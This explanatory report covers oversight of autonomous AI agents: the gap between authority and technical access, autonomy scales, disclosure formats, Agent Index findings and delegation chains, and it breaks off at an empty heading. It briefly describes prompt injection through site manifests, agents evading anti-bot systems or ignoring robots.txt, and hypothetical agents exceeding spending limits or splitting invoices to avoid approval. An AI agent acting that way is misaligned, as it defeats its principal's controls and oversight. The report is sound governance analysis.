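# Oversight of autonomous AI agents and the disclosure of what they are authorised to do

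## What an agent's authority is and who oversees it

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions over several steps to reach a goal someone has set. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write and run code, change records and pay invoices, often with nobody checking each step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its deployer is the organisation that uses it and is responsible for that use. The deployer may have bought the agent from a provider, the company that built it. An agent's authority is the range of actions it has been permitted to take by someone entitled to permit them. This permission is usually set out in a policy, a contract or a manager's instruction, while what the agent can actually do depends on passwords, keys and software settings. Much of the difficulty of overseeing agents comes from differences between what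 they are permitted to do and what they are able to do.

There is no agreed test for what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition covers what the system is permitted to do. This vagueness causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to issue a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

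*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, probably draws the most useful line for oversight between agents and other uses of AI models. It describes an agent as running a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the available tools, observes the result, and repeats. This excludes a single prompt and its answer, as well as a fixed workflow that calls a model at one step. The model plans, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also include checkpoints where a person must approve an action. A deployer can therefore change what an agent does without changing the model.

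### Means and permission

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends a bank payment. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes guidance for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5. The framework ties an agent's reach to two features of its tools. The first is which systems the tools connect to, which may be a sealed test environment, the organisation's own databases or outside services. The second is whether the agent can only read from those systems or can also write to them. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool and can do whatever a person could do with the same machine, so a reader would learn very little from a list of their tools.

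Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, grade an agent's reach in five steps. At the first, the agent works only on text it is given. The second allows safe local tools, such as a program that flags missing fields in a form, and the third allows read-only access to outside sources. The fourth allows changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, and the fifth allows changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, not of whoever approved it. This seems right, because a mistaken payment is no easier to recover when a manager has approved it.

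Having a tool is different from having permission to use it. In a report for Apollo Research on how people might lose control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call the means of affecting the world "affordances" and the authorisation to use them "permissions". They recommend restricting each separately.

A hypothetical purchasing agent may pay suppliers on its company's approved list up to £5,000 per payment, and needs a manager's approval to pay them more. It holds a credential for the company's bank account. The bank's system has no record of the supplier list or the £5,000 limit. It checks only that the credential is valid and that the account has enough money, so the agent is able to pay £50,000 to a stranger even though it is not permitted to.

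*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's competencies, meaning its powers of reasoning, from its authority, which is an institutional matter of what the agent may do and what it may require of others. Greater skill therefore doesn't give an agent more authority, so a purchasing agent that gets better at spotting bargains keeps the same spending limit unless someone raises it.

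Companies have long had the same gap between what their staff can do and what they are authorised to do. Many clerks could misuse a bank login but don't. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that this works because professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of dismissal restrain people well beyond what access controls do, and that much of this restraint has no straightforward equivalent in software. Shajari does not measure this, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lends the argument some support. The agents in that study could send email, run commands and manage files on their own, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

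Shajari also gives a formal way to compare authorities, which helps when somebody claims to have "reduced" an agent's authority. A ⪯ B means that authority A is no more permissive than authority B on any dimension, such as amount, payee or need for approval, so B allows every request that A allows. Some pairs of authorities cannot be ranked this way. If the company raises the purchasing agent's limit to £8,000 but cuts its supplier list to three names, the new authority is wider on amount but narrower on payee, so neither version contains the other.

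An AI system's authority can also vary within one organisation. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which reports interviews with practitioners, describes an organisation that used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise its old software but kept high-stakes architectural decisions firmly under human control. A statement that a company "uses AI agents with human oversight" therefore does not specify what any particular agent may do.

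### Authority and autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent decides how to proceed without a person's input. IMDA distinguishes it from the agent's "action-space", the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent told to use its own judgement has much more autonomy than one that must follow a detailed written procedure.

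IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for the action-space. Treating the two as synonyms does little harm where the software enforces every permission. In the purchasing example, it would hide the problem, which is that the agent can make a £50,000 payment it has no authority to make.

IMDA's illustration uses a software engineering agent in four configurations:

| | Narrow range of actions | Wide range of actions |
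|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Lists the files in a directory; needs approval to open a particular one | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **High autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and puts it into live use unaided |

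Other cases also show that an agent's power and its autonomy can vary independently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background without supervision. Safin and Balta, who write about regulated settings, describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot alter an official record. They contrast this with what they call a supertool, which can update a database or send a formal notice but acts only when an official triggers each step.

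Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy and its reach as separate design choices. Safin and Balta accept that a designer can set them separately but argue that in practice autonomy limits reach. The more an agent does unattended, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably alone. They support this with reasoning and two worked examples from the public sector, without measurements. The rule is sensible for designers, though it gives no figure for how much reach an agent should have at a given degree of autonomy.

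The purchasing agent does not fit neatly in any one cell of the table, because it makes payments below £5,000 alone but needs the manager's approval for payments above that. This approval rule sets both its autonomy and its authority, since an £8,000 payment is within its authority only if the manager approves it.

### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of automation long predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment, and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues to sort agents by risk. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. They hold the model, tools, computer and request constant to show that the level is a design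 choice.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | The research request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps when asked | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests queries and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
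| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for direction; the user responds with feedback | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent chooses the datasets and asks for a login and for confirmation of the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

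On this scale, the purchasing agent works at level 4 for large payments and close to level 5 for small ones. Real products also span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public information without testing the agents' behaviour. Chat assistants mostly fell at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms changed level between design and use. A person configures the agent step by step, but once deployed it often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed record.

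An agent's level number is meaningful only with the scale it comes from. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the user has only an emergency off-switch, whereas Safin and Balta's adaptation of that level lets the human intervene. *Agents of Chaos* uses a different scale, by Mirsky, on which a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone.

Many deployers will want to use Level 4, which assumes that the agent recognises which actions are consequential enough to need approval and that the approver reads requests before agreeing to them. Feng and colleagues leave both as open problems. A fixed threshold such as £5,000 mostly solves the first, provided that something other than the agent checks the amount, but it does not help ensure that the approver reads the request.

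Autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a chosen success rate. The involvement it needed determines its autonomy level. However, this partly measures competence. An agent that pays invoices badly without supervision would fail the unaided round and so miss level 5, even though it runs unsupervised. Someone worried about the payments would do better to ask what the agent's design lets it do without anyone else's input.

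### Disclosed authority, technical access and actions taken

An agent's disclosed authority, technical access and past actions can be compared as three sets of actions. Disclosed authority (D) is what the agent may do according to a document, register entry or credential, in any format from a policy paper to a machine-readable file. Technical access (T) is what the connected systems would let it do, regardless of what has been disclosed. The third set (X) contains the actions it has actually taken. Any approval counts as part of the action, so an £8,000 transaction with a manager's approval and one without it are different members. X always lies inside T, because an agent can only do what the systems let it do. If an action the deployer thought impossible appears in the log, the deployer was wrong about T. D need not contain, or be contained in, either T or X.

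Suppose the company's register correctly gives the purchasing agent's limit as £5,000, but the bank credential has no limit. T is then wider than D. The payment log may show no violations for years, and only someone who inspects the credential will find the gap. If the agent then pays £7,200 without approval, X has gone outside D as well. IMDA calls this an unauthorised action, a term that expressly includes acting without escalating for human approval where a person, policy or procedure required it.

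An agent can also have less access than its disclosed authority implies, as happens if the bank caps the credential at £2,000 and nobody updates the register. No money is misdirected, but a supplier who relied on the entry waits for a £4,000 payment that the agent cannot make. An agent may also do much less than its access and authority allow. If it has paid only four suppliers, never more than £900 at a time, nobody could infer a £5,000 limit from its payment record, and the record is no evidence that anything would stop a larger payment.

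An agent's disclosed authority can also differ from its actual authority. Suppose the agent settles a £12,000 invoice in three payments of £4,000, each within the limit as stated in the register. If the finance director who set the limit meant it to apply to each purchase rather than each payment, the agent has exceeded its authority while complying with the disclosed limit.

An agent's authority also changes over time, sometimes faster than the entry that describes it. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent's order is authorised and queued. Before the order is sent, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, although nobody has edited a policy. A system that treats queued orders as already approved sends the order anyway.

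### Who oversees an agent

Four kinds of overseer have an interest in these comparisons. The deployer grants the authority and can usually withdraw it, so it needs to know all three sets soon enough to step in. If a provider runs the agent, the deployer may have to obtain some of this information by contract. An independent auditor needs to know the disclosed authority and needs evidence of the actual settings and actions that does not depend on the deployer's word. A regulator needs to know which organisation is responsible for the agent, whether the agent's limits satisfy the law, and when the agent has broken those limits, all in a form that allows comparison between firms. An outside party dealing with the agent, such as a supplier, bank or website operator, needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, whose agent it is, and whether the agent is authorised to take the action in question.

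Outside parties often have the least information about an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that runs every agent in a system can govern the whole system, but has less control once its agents meet those of other organisations. On the open internet there may be no common rules. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could check. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so a site's operator could easily mistake the agent for a person and never ask what it was allowed to do.

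## How an agent's authority is disclosed

A supplier or website operator who realises that it is dealing with an agent still needs somewhere to look up what the agent may do. A useful disclosure gives the agent's principal, the person responsible for it, its purpose, the actions it may take, its limits on data and spending, the actions that need someone's approval, the date its authority runs out, and a way to stop it. For the purchasing agent, the company could write this entry:

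| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 01, an AI system |
| Principal | Example Components Ltd |
| Responsible person | The finance director, with a name, telephone number and email address |
| Purpose | Buying workshop supplies |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes from, order from and pay suppliers on the approved list of 1 September 2026 |
| Actions never permitted | Adding a supplier; changing a supplier's bank details |
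| Data | May read purchase orders and invoices; may not read payroll or customer records |
| Spending limit | £5,000 per purchase, counting all payments for the same purchase together; £40,000 per calendar month |
| Approval | The purchasing manager must approve any purchase above £5,000 before the agent pays |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, unless the finance director renews it |
| Stopping the agent | Call the finance desk, which can suspend the agent's bank credential at any hour; this does not recall payments already sent |

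Writing such an entry mostly means deciding what the original permission left open. This one, for example, rules out splitting a £12,000 invoice into three unapproved payments and adds a monthly spending limit. Without that limit, the agent could make any number of £4,900 purchases and stay within its authority.

If the finance director leaves and nobody reviews the agent, the expiry date ends its authority in December instead of letting it continue under the name of someone who no longer works there. But the bank credential will keep working until someone cancels it, because the bank checks none of these limits. A careful company would therefore also mark which limits its software enforces.

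### Provider documentation and system cards

Providers describe their agents in product documentation and sometimes in a system card, a report on a system's test results and safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for four of the 30 products they studied: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, so what qualifies is evidently a matter of judgement. For most of the other chat-based agents, providers rely on documentation for the underlying model, which doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory or harness.

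A system card covers a product that thousands of customers may set up differently, so even a thorough card doesn't show what a particular customer's agent is authorised to do. The card for ChatGPT Agent reports tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), hallucinations, fairness and cyber capabilities, among other things, but a supplier couldn't learn from it whether a customer's agent may spend £5,000.

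Businesses can build their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform. By default, these agents need approval for their actions, but the customer decides this when setting up the agent, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot can therefore document the default accurately and still leave an outsider with the wrong idea of how a particular customer's agent works, because only the customer, as the deployer, can disclose how it is set up.

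*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more uniform product description. Its template has 33 fields, including intended uses, tools, guardrails, restrictions on customers, and procedures for monitoring the system and shutting it down. These fields cover several items in the purchasing agent's entry, but they too describe the product as the developer supplies it.

### Agent cards

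Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents built by different companies find one another and exchange tasks. An agent that accepts tasks this way has an agent card, a small JSON text file at a fixed location on its web server. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists the card's required fields: a name, a description, a version number, the interfaces for reaching the agent, its capabilities, its default input and output formats, and its skills.

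Two of these names, "capabilities" and "skills", could mislead a reader looking for the agent's authority. "Capabilities" covers communication features, such as whether the agent can send a reply piece by piece. "Skills" are closer to describing authority, but Google Cloud calls them "largely a descriptive concept", meaning behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. The sample card in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a fictional route planner with two skills, finding routes that allow for traffic and drawing custom maps. A client can work out from the card what to ask for. If the planner could also buy toll passes with its principal's money, the card would have no standard field for its spending limit.

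There is also no standard field for a principal, an approval rule, an expiry date or a way to switch the agent off. An optional field names the organisation that provides the agent. The security fields set out how a caller must prove its identity before giving the agent work, but they do not specify what the agent may do to others.

Some of what is missing from the card appears elsewhere in the protocol. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows an agent that needs human approval for a destructive action to mark its task as awaiting authorisation and pause. The client may discover an approval rule only when the agent reaches it, which is too late for a supplier that has already promised a delivery date. A client can also ask the agent to cancel a task, but the protocol does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

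Companies can add fields to the card through extensions, a use the A2A Project foresees. Since anyone may define an extension, two companies could describe spending limits in incompatible ways. At least one company, the marketing software maker Storyteq, deliberately keeps permissions out of the card. It controls its agents' access to tools through a separate key and advises readers not to expect fields for tools or permissions there.

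The agent's operator may also sign the card cryptographically. A reader can then check that nobody has altered it and that it comes from the claimed provider. The agent needs a separate credential to show that a principal granted it any authority.

It is unclear how many agent cards outsiders can read. Staufer and colleagues found support for A2A in six of their 30 agents, all of them business platforms. *A2A agent card*, a page from the website-analysis company Lumar, says that in August 2026 the cards were generally available within the agent platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but it reports no verifiably identified publisher on the open web. This can't be quite complete, since specification.website's *A2A agent cards* includes the site's own working card as an example. Still, a supplier that receives an order today probably cannot count on finding a card for the agent that sent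 it.

### The agent-permissions.json proposal

A permission manifest is a machine-readable file that lists what an agent may do, or what a site or tool allows agents to do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that website owners write these manifests. Each would cover any agent that visits the site, whoever its principal is.

The model is robots.txt, a text file that site owners have used since 1994 to mark which pages automated crawlers should leave alone. It was designed for programs that fetch and index pages, and it cannot distinguish reading a form from submitting it. Marro and colleagues argue that owners who want to allow some uses and forbid others must either block all automated visitors, including useful ones such as accessibility tools, or build a system of accounts and access keys, which is beyond many small sites. The owner of a travel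 site might want to let agents check seat availability but have a person approve each booking, and there is no standard way to express this.

The proposed file, agent-permissions.json, sits at a fixed location on the site, and an individual page can link to a different version that overrides it. It has four parts:

- Metadata, which is compulsory, gives the version of the format, the time of the last update and the file's author.
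- Resource rules, also compulsory, allow or forbid particular actions on particular parts of a page.
- Action guidelines express broader rules in ordinary language.
- API references point to interfaces made for software, which agents should use in preference to the web page where they exist.

A resource rule allows or forbids an action on part of a web page. It combines a verb for the action, such as reading content, clicking an element or submitting a form, with a selector that identifies the part of the page. Web designers already use these selectors to style pages, so owners need no new markup. A rule can also set conditions, including a maximum rate, a limit on simultaneous requests, permitted hours or human confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour.

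Action guidelines cover conduct that doesn't correspond to a single button. Each is a sentence preceded by a term such as MUST or SHOULD NOT. One example requires agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create, and another forbids them from sending direct messages to users other than the site's administrators. Software can check a resource rule before a click takes effect, but a guideline works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it.

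Suppose one of the purchasing agent's suppliers publishes a manifest that lets agents browse freely but requires a human to confirm each order before they submit it. The agent must follow both the supplier's rules and its own company's. Although the company lets it spend £5,000 on its own, it needs a person to confirm even a £30 box of screws from this supplier. The supplier might also want to cap the value of agents' orders, but none of the conditions in the proposal deals with money, so the cap would have to go into a guideline.

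Marro and colleagues deliberately prescribe no means of enforcement, and they give three reasons:

1. Compulsory enforcement would require equipment and staff that many sites, especially small ones, do not have.
2. A standard that covers only permissions is a manageable problem with a stable format.
3. Methods of detecting and blocking agents will keep changing, and separating them from the standard means that nobody has to redefine the permissions each time.

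A site can still add its own enforcement. Its operators would then check whether a visitor is following the published rules, rather than whether it is automated or malicious.

The reasons are sound, but they make the proposal depend on agents' willingness to comply. Marro and colleagues "suspect that many agents would be compliant if given the opportunity", as the big search engines are with robots.txt, but acknowledge that data scrapers often ignore that file. They expect agent developers to cooperate because compliant agents should meet fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out. They also expect the manifest to suit shops, booking services and government portals better than sites funded by advertising, which lose money when software rather than people reads their pages.

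Recent behaviour gives some reason to doubt that agents will obey manifests. Staufer and colleagues found that only six of the 30 agents they studied came with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and that agents acting for a user often ignore it. Browser Use markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant and so falls outside rules meant for crawlers. That argument would not apply to a manifest addressed to agents, so they might be more likely to obey one. Marro and colleagues have built a library that reads manifests and a tool that drafts them from plain-language instructions, which makes the scheme look practical, but they have not yet measured whether agents obey the manifests.

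The guidelines also create a security problem, because a hostile site could use them for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent reads to change what it does. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat a manifest as untrusted text, like the rest of the page. An agent therefore has to take a site's restrictions seriously but refuse any guideline that would have it act against its principal. A badly designed agent could ignore the restrictions or obey a hostile guideline.

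None of these formats, in its standard form, has room for everything in the purchasing agent's entry:

| | Provider documentation or system card | A2A agent card | agent-permissions.json |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | The provider | The agent's operator | The website owner |
| Principal | Not given; the product has many users | No field | Not given; covers any visiting agent |
| Responsible person | The provider's contact details at most | Optional name of the providing organisation | The author of the file |
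| Purpose | Intended uses | Description and skills | Not covered |
| Permitted actions | What the product can do | Skills it is likely to perform well | Actions allowed or forbidden on each part of a page |
| Data and spending limits | Depend on the customer's settings | No field | Rates and hours; money only in a guideline |
| Approval | The product's defaults | No field; the agent can request it during a task | A condition on any resource rule |
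| Expiry | Not given | No field | Time of last update only |
| Stopping the agent | Sometimes described | No field; a client can ask to cancel a task | Not covered |

A company could put its full entry on an ordinary web page today, but another company's software would not be able to find or interpret it.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The *2025 AI Agent Index* is the most systematic source of evidence on what providers disclose. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business workflow platforms. Each had to be publicly available, suited to general tasks, usable with little set-up and able to make at least three tool calls unaided. Each also had to be prominent, judged by search volume, the developer's market value or its standing in the industry.

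Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. They used public documents, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but ran no tests of their own. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to suggest corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The cutoff was 31 December 2025.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. More than half of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Business platforms had no information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one. Developers published capability test results for nine of the 30 agents, but published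 no internal safety test results for 25.

In the Index, 21 agents had no documented default disclosure that they were AI, and seven had stable identifiers. Business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people they were dealing with an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, so a website can use a published key to check that a request came from that product. The check does not establish who the user is or what they authorised.

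Developers documented how to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. The researchers found no such documentation for four others that run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A company might therefore find nothing in its provider's documentation with which to complete the last line of the purchasing agent's entry.

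These figures measure public disclosure, not safety. The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that the feature was absent. A developer marked "None found" for safety tests may therefore have tested extensively in private. A documented stop button may also not work, because the researchers did not test it. The researchers read sources in English and Mandarin and could have missed documents in other languages.

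The Index also cannot show what authority deployers have given their agents. For platforms where customers build their own agents, it records the most capable version a customer could readily set up, which may be far more powerful than the one a given company runs. It excludes specialised agents, such as those for legal work, and agents that companies use only internally, so it would probably not cover a bespoke purchasing agent.

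Comparison with the previous year is also difficult. Casper and colleagues covered 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024 and found a formal safety policy for 19.4% of them. The 2025 edition found a reference to a safety framework for half of its agents. Much of the difference could be due to selection, because more than a quarter of the earlier systems came from academic groups, whereas the later edition concentrated on prominent products, many from large companies. The products have also changed since December 2025, so the figures are most useful as a baseline for later counts.

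### Objections to publishing an agent's limits

Publishing the purchasing agent's entry would help a fraudster, because it gives the amount below which nobody checks a purchase. The fraudster could then forge an invoice just under that amount, for £4,900. If the company also published its supplier list, the fraudster would know which names to put on the invoice. Staufer and colleagues considered whether their own list of safety gaps might similarly guide attackers. They published it because all the information was already public and they thought the benefits outweighed the risk. The first reason does not apply to a spending threshold that only the company knows.

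Secrecy offers limited protection, though. In 2025, security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, for which Staufer and colleagues could find no published safety evaluation. Attackers can also discover some limits by trial and error, for instance by sending increasingly large invoices. The objection to disclosure is strongest for details that make fraud easier, such as thresholds, and weak for the principal's name or a telephone number for stopping the agent.

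Limits can be commercially sensitive too. A seller who knows that an agent may spend £5,000 without approval has a reason to quote £4,950. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a design principle called "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate based on declared capabilities without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This protects a company's methods but does not help it keep the limit itself secret.

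The third objection is that disclosure takes too much work. Marro and colleagues have a fair answer for website owners, since a small site can publish a plain file and leave it alone until the site changes. Deployers have more to do, because they must write an entry for each agent and correct it whenever a limit, a supplier list or a responsible person changes. This is hardest for small firms, which may have nobody whose job it is. But the work involved does not fully explain the missing disclosures, because the business platforms with the emptiest safety fields in the Index include products from IBM and Salesforce, which can afford to write documentation.

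The usual reply is that an agent can disclose different amounts of detail to different readers. A2A already allows this. Alongside its public card, an agent can have an extended card for clients that prove their identity, and the contents can vary by client. The extended card might include extra skills, usage quotas or settings for a particular customer. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) goes further by proposing that an agent would hold a set of claims about itself and present only those relevant to the interaction. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official standing submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's criticism that A2A cards expose all of an agent's capabilities during discovery seems overstated, since an agent can keep some of them for the extended card.

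The public version of the purchasing agent's entry could identify it as an AI agent and give only the company's name, the agent's general purpose, the expiry date and the number to call to stop it. A supplier that has proved its identity could also learn that it is on the approved list and whether a particular order is within the agent's authority, without seeing the £5,000 threshold. The bank would need the exact limits and the name of the approver, and an auditor or regulator would need the whole entry.

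This arrangement addresses much of the concern about fraud and commercial secrets, provided the company can verify who is asking. Some information is still unsafe to include even in a private version. The A2A specification advises against putting anything in an extended card that would be dangerous if it leaked, and a supplier with many orders to place could still work out the threshold from the answers it receives. Small firms also have more work to do, because they must keep several versions consistent. Outsiders would find it hard to detect inconsistencies, since a supplier and a bank could hold different accounts of the agent's authority without knowing it. An auditor would therefore need to see the full entry and every version the company has given out.

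## How authority is granted to an agent and passed on

Suppose a supplier receives an email ordering £3,000 of drill bits, with the entry for Purchasing agent 01 attached. The entry may be accurate, but the supplier cannot tell from the email, which would look the same if a fraudster had copied the entry from the company's website or made it up.

Websites have a similar problem with agents that browse them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in their web requests. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, which does not send this text. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* argues that the line of text is of little use because any program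 can send it.

A cryptographic signature makes a credential harder to fake. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text. A fraudster without the secret key can't write a new credential that passes the check. Whoever checks the signature still has to know whose key it is, and the signed text may still be false.

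### Authenticated delegation

Delegation means giving an agent part of one's own authority, whether the giver is a person or another agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let an outsider verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action in question.

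Their design extends two existing standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets one online service use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. For example, a traveller can allow a calendar service to read flight times from an airline. The calendar service receives an access token, a digital pass that it sends to the airline with each request. The token's scope defines what it allows, such as reading bookings but not changing them. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. A login service, called an OpenID provider, checks the user's identity and issues a signed ID token that other services can verify.

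For the purchasing agent, the proposal would work as follows:

1. The purchasing manager logs in to the company's OpenID provider, which issues an ID token for the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider, so that outsiders can look it up there. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and, if the company wishes, details of what the agent can and can't do.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out the agent's scope, its expiry date and an address where services can check whether anyone has revoked it.
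4. The agent presents these tokens to a supplier when it places an order.
5. The supplier's system checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches the manager and the agent, and makes sure that it is still valid and covers the order.

Details about an agent can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video assessment that it can't process, and the doctor overlooks a standard caveat in the agent's diagnosis. If the agent's token had specified that the agent could read only text, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

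Writing an agent's scope is harder than signing it. People could disagree about whether "Buy workshop supplies" includes a workbench. A list of suppliers and a £5,000 limit are much less open to dispute, and ordinary software can check purchases against them. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing an agent's scope on precise limits to the resources it can use, with instructions in ordinary language only as further guidance. A language model could draft the precise rules from a manager's instructions, and the manager would then correct and approve them. South and colleagues acknowledge that managers may miss errors in the draft and that an attacker could use prompt injection to widen the scope. They leave the question of how reliably a model can turn instructions into rules to future work, so the proposal is best read as a design that still needs testing.

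The delegation token shows that the manager authorised the agent to spend £5,000, but not that the company allows the manager to spend that much. A supplier that wanted proof of the manager's authority would need another signed grant, from the company to the manager.

### Chains of agents

Suppose the company lets the purchasing manager spend up to £20,000 per purchase, and the manager gives the purchasing agent its £5,000 limit. The agent then hands the routine orders to a sub-agent (another agent that does part of its work) and gives it a limit of £1,000. Each grant must lie within the one before it, because nobody can pass on authority they don't have. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this narrowing "attenuation".

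If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the sets of actions that the three grants allow, the sub-agent's effective authority is their intersection:

E = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃

An action is within the sub-agent's authority only if every grant in the chain allows it. When each grant lies within the one before, E is simply the last grant. The formula matters when somebody makes a mistake, as with the data in this example:

| | Manager's grant | Purchasing agent's grant | Sub-agent's grant | Sub-agent's effective authority |
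|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per purchase | £20,000 | £5,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Goods | Workshop supplies and machinery | Workshop supplies | Screws and drill bits | Screws and drill bits |
| Data | Purchase orders, invoices and own team's payroll | Purchase orders and invoices | Invoices and own team's payroll | Invoices |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

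The manager may read the team's payroll, but the purchasing agent may not, so the agent can't pass that right on to a sub-agent. Nor can it pass on a higher spending limit than its own £5,000. If it mistakenly gave its sub-agent a £10,000 limit, the sub-agent could still spend only £5,000.

The manager can approve an £8,000 purchase that is above the agent's usual limit, which gives the agent new authority for that purchase only. Approving a £25,000 machine would not authorise the agent to buy it, because the manager isn't authorised to spend that much either.

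The rule is not enough when a limit applies to a total. If the agent creates ten sub-agents and each spends £1,000 on the same purchase, every payment is within its sub-agent's £1,000 limit, but the £10,000 total is twice what the agent may spend. Intersecting the grants separately for each payment won't catch this. The system also has to keep a running total across all the sub-agents and check it before each payment goes out.

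Existing technology can support a chain of delegation through OAuth Token Exchange, in which an agent swaps its token for another that names both the user and the agent acting for them. trackr.live's *Non-Human Identity for Agentic Systems* describes a chain in which each exchange narrows the scope, until the last token lets one tool read a single resource for the next minute. Ibrahim and Li object that OAuth was never designed to handle long chains efficiently. Each further delegation needs another token, and a token's contents can't be changed after it is created.

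Delegation chains are even harder to manage when they cross between companies. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The project agent passes on its user's limits in plain English, and the accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset. Either the user or the project agent then approves it. Approval by the user seems much safer, because otherwise one agent checks another's interpretation of the limits, and a hostile document could have misled both. The accounting agent's system also has to apply the limits, and the user can't ensure from outside that it does.

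### Withdrawing authority

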